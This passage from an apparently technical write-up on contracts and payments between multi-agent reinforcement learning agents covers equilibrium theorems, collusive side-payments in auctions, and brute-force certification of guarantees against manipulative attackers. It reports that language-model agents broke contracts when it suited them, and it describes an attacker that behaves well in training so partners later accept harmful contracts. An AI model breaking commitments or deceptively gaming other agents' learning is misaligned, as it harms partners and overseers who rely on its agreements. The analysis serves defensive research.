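Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, as long as the fine f is above 1. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets −3 + f, which is then better than −2. Under a cap, protection and cooperation were in conflict at this threshold. A fine above it secures both, because the payment comes out of the defector's reward and neither player can withdraw it. This guarantee counts transfers as real reward. If they only change the learning signal, the exploited agent still ends up with −3.

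Contracts can also work in the Escape Room. If a contract pays an agent 2 for going to the lever, that agent ends up with at least 1, even if its partner never goes to the door.

The main theorem covers games in which every agent sees the full state. If contracts can specify large enough transfers for any state and combination of actions, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* achieves the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats. The proof uses a contract that fines agents for departing from the best joint policy, with a fine equal to the most an agent could earn in the whole game.

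The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. The proposer can demand a signing payment so large that the others end up no better off than without a contract. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can collect 1 and finish with 0 while its partner stays at −2. The result also requires a single proposer. When two agents can propose at different stages, one may steer the game towards a state that strengthens its position when the other proposes, and the total payoff can fall short of the optimum.

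An agent can protect itself by vetoing contracts it can see are bad, but a saboteur can veto every proposal and leave everyone at −2. Contracts could therefore support a certificate for each honest agent, but not one for the group's welfare.

The theorem describes equilibria and doesn't show that learning agents reach them. Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs each. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning with contracts came close to the optimum in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Their improved method first trains the agents under randomly chosen contracts, so they learn what each contract is worth to them, then freezes that behaviour and trains them to propose and accept contracts. In the more complex games, it nearly always matched or beat a single controller that directed all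 the agents.

None of these agents was a saboteur, but an attacker could behave well under a harmful contract in the first phase so that its partners overvalue the contract and accept it later. A recipient could guard against this by judging each contract by its worst case, which is −1.5 for a cooperator in the example above.

### Payments that harm an outsider

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) proves a guarantee that doesn't require signed contracts. In its model, each user sets a payment rule for a no-regret agent and keeps it fixed while the agents learn, and every payment is deducted from the payer's reward. With two players, no equilibrium between the users leaves either user worse off than without payments. If one were worse off, that user could restore the original game by returning whatever they received and stopping their other payments.

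The argument fails with three or more players, because an agent can't cancel payments between two others. The paper's analysis of auctions shows that such payments can hurt the seller. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. The bidder with the highest value can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero, then win the item at a price of zero. Every bidder gains, but the seller earns nothing. A certificate for "the group" must therefore specify who belongs to it.

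### Who enforces a contract

The agents in *Get It in Writing* can't break a contract, because the environment changes their rewards directly. Agents built on language models can, and *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that such agents did so when it suited them. Forbidding violations in the prompt reduced them, often at a substantial loss of utility, and the paper concludes that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that language-model agents did poorly on a bargaining task when their positions were unequal, as they are at the lever and the door. A certificate based on contracts thus depends on an enforcer that the attacker can't influence.

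### Computing guarantees for small games

In a small enough game, a computer can check every manipulation strategy, working backwards from the last round. Let V_t(θ) be the lowest total environment reward that an attacker can force on a recipient with policy θ from round t onwards. Then

V_t(θ) = min [expected environment reward in round t + V_{t+1}(θ′)]

where the minimum runs over the attacker's moves and incentives, and θ′ is the recipient's policy after its update. Suppose the recipient in the Prisoner's Dilemma rounds θ to whole percentages, and the attacker chooses between two moves and 31 values of η_C − η_D. That makes 6,262 cases per round, or about 626 million over 100,000 rounds, which a laptop can handle. If the recipient updates from random samples, θ′ is random and the formula uses the expected value of V_{t+1}.

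For LIO's own learning rule with a cap above 1, the answer approaches −3 per round, because the attacker can keep defecting while rewarding the recipient for cooperating indefinitely. The method would be more useful for comparing modified rules, but each additional thing the recipient remembers, such as a running total, multiplies the number of cases.

The number of cases also grows steeply with the number of agents. In ER(4,3), even an honest agent that ignored its observations and rounded its probabilities to whole percentages would have 5,151 possible policies, and three such agents would have about 137 billion combinations. Real LIO agents respond to every agent's position and use neural networks with many weights, so this method couldn't certify a learning rule for Cleanup, though it could expose a bad one in a toy game.
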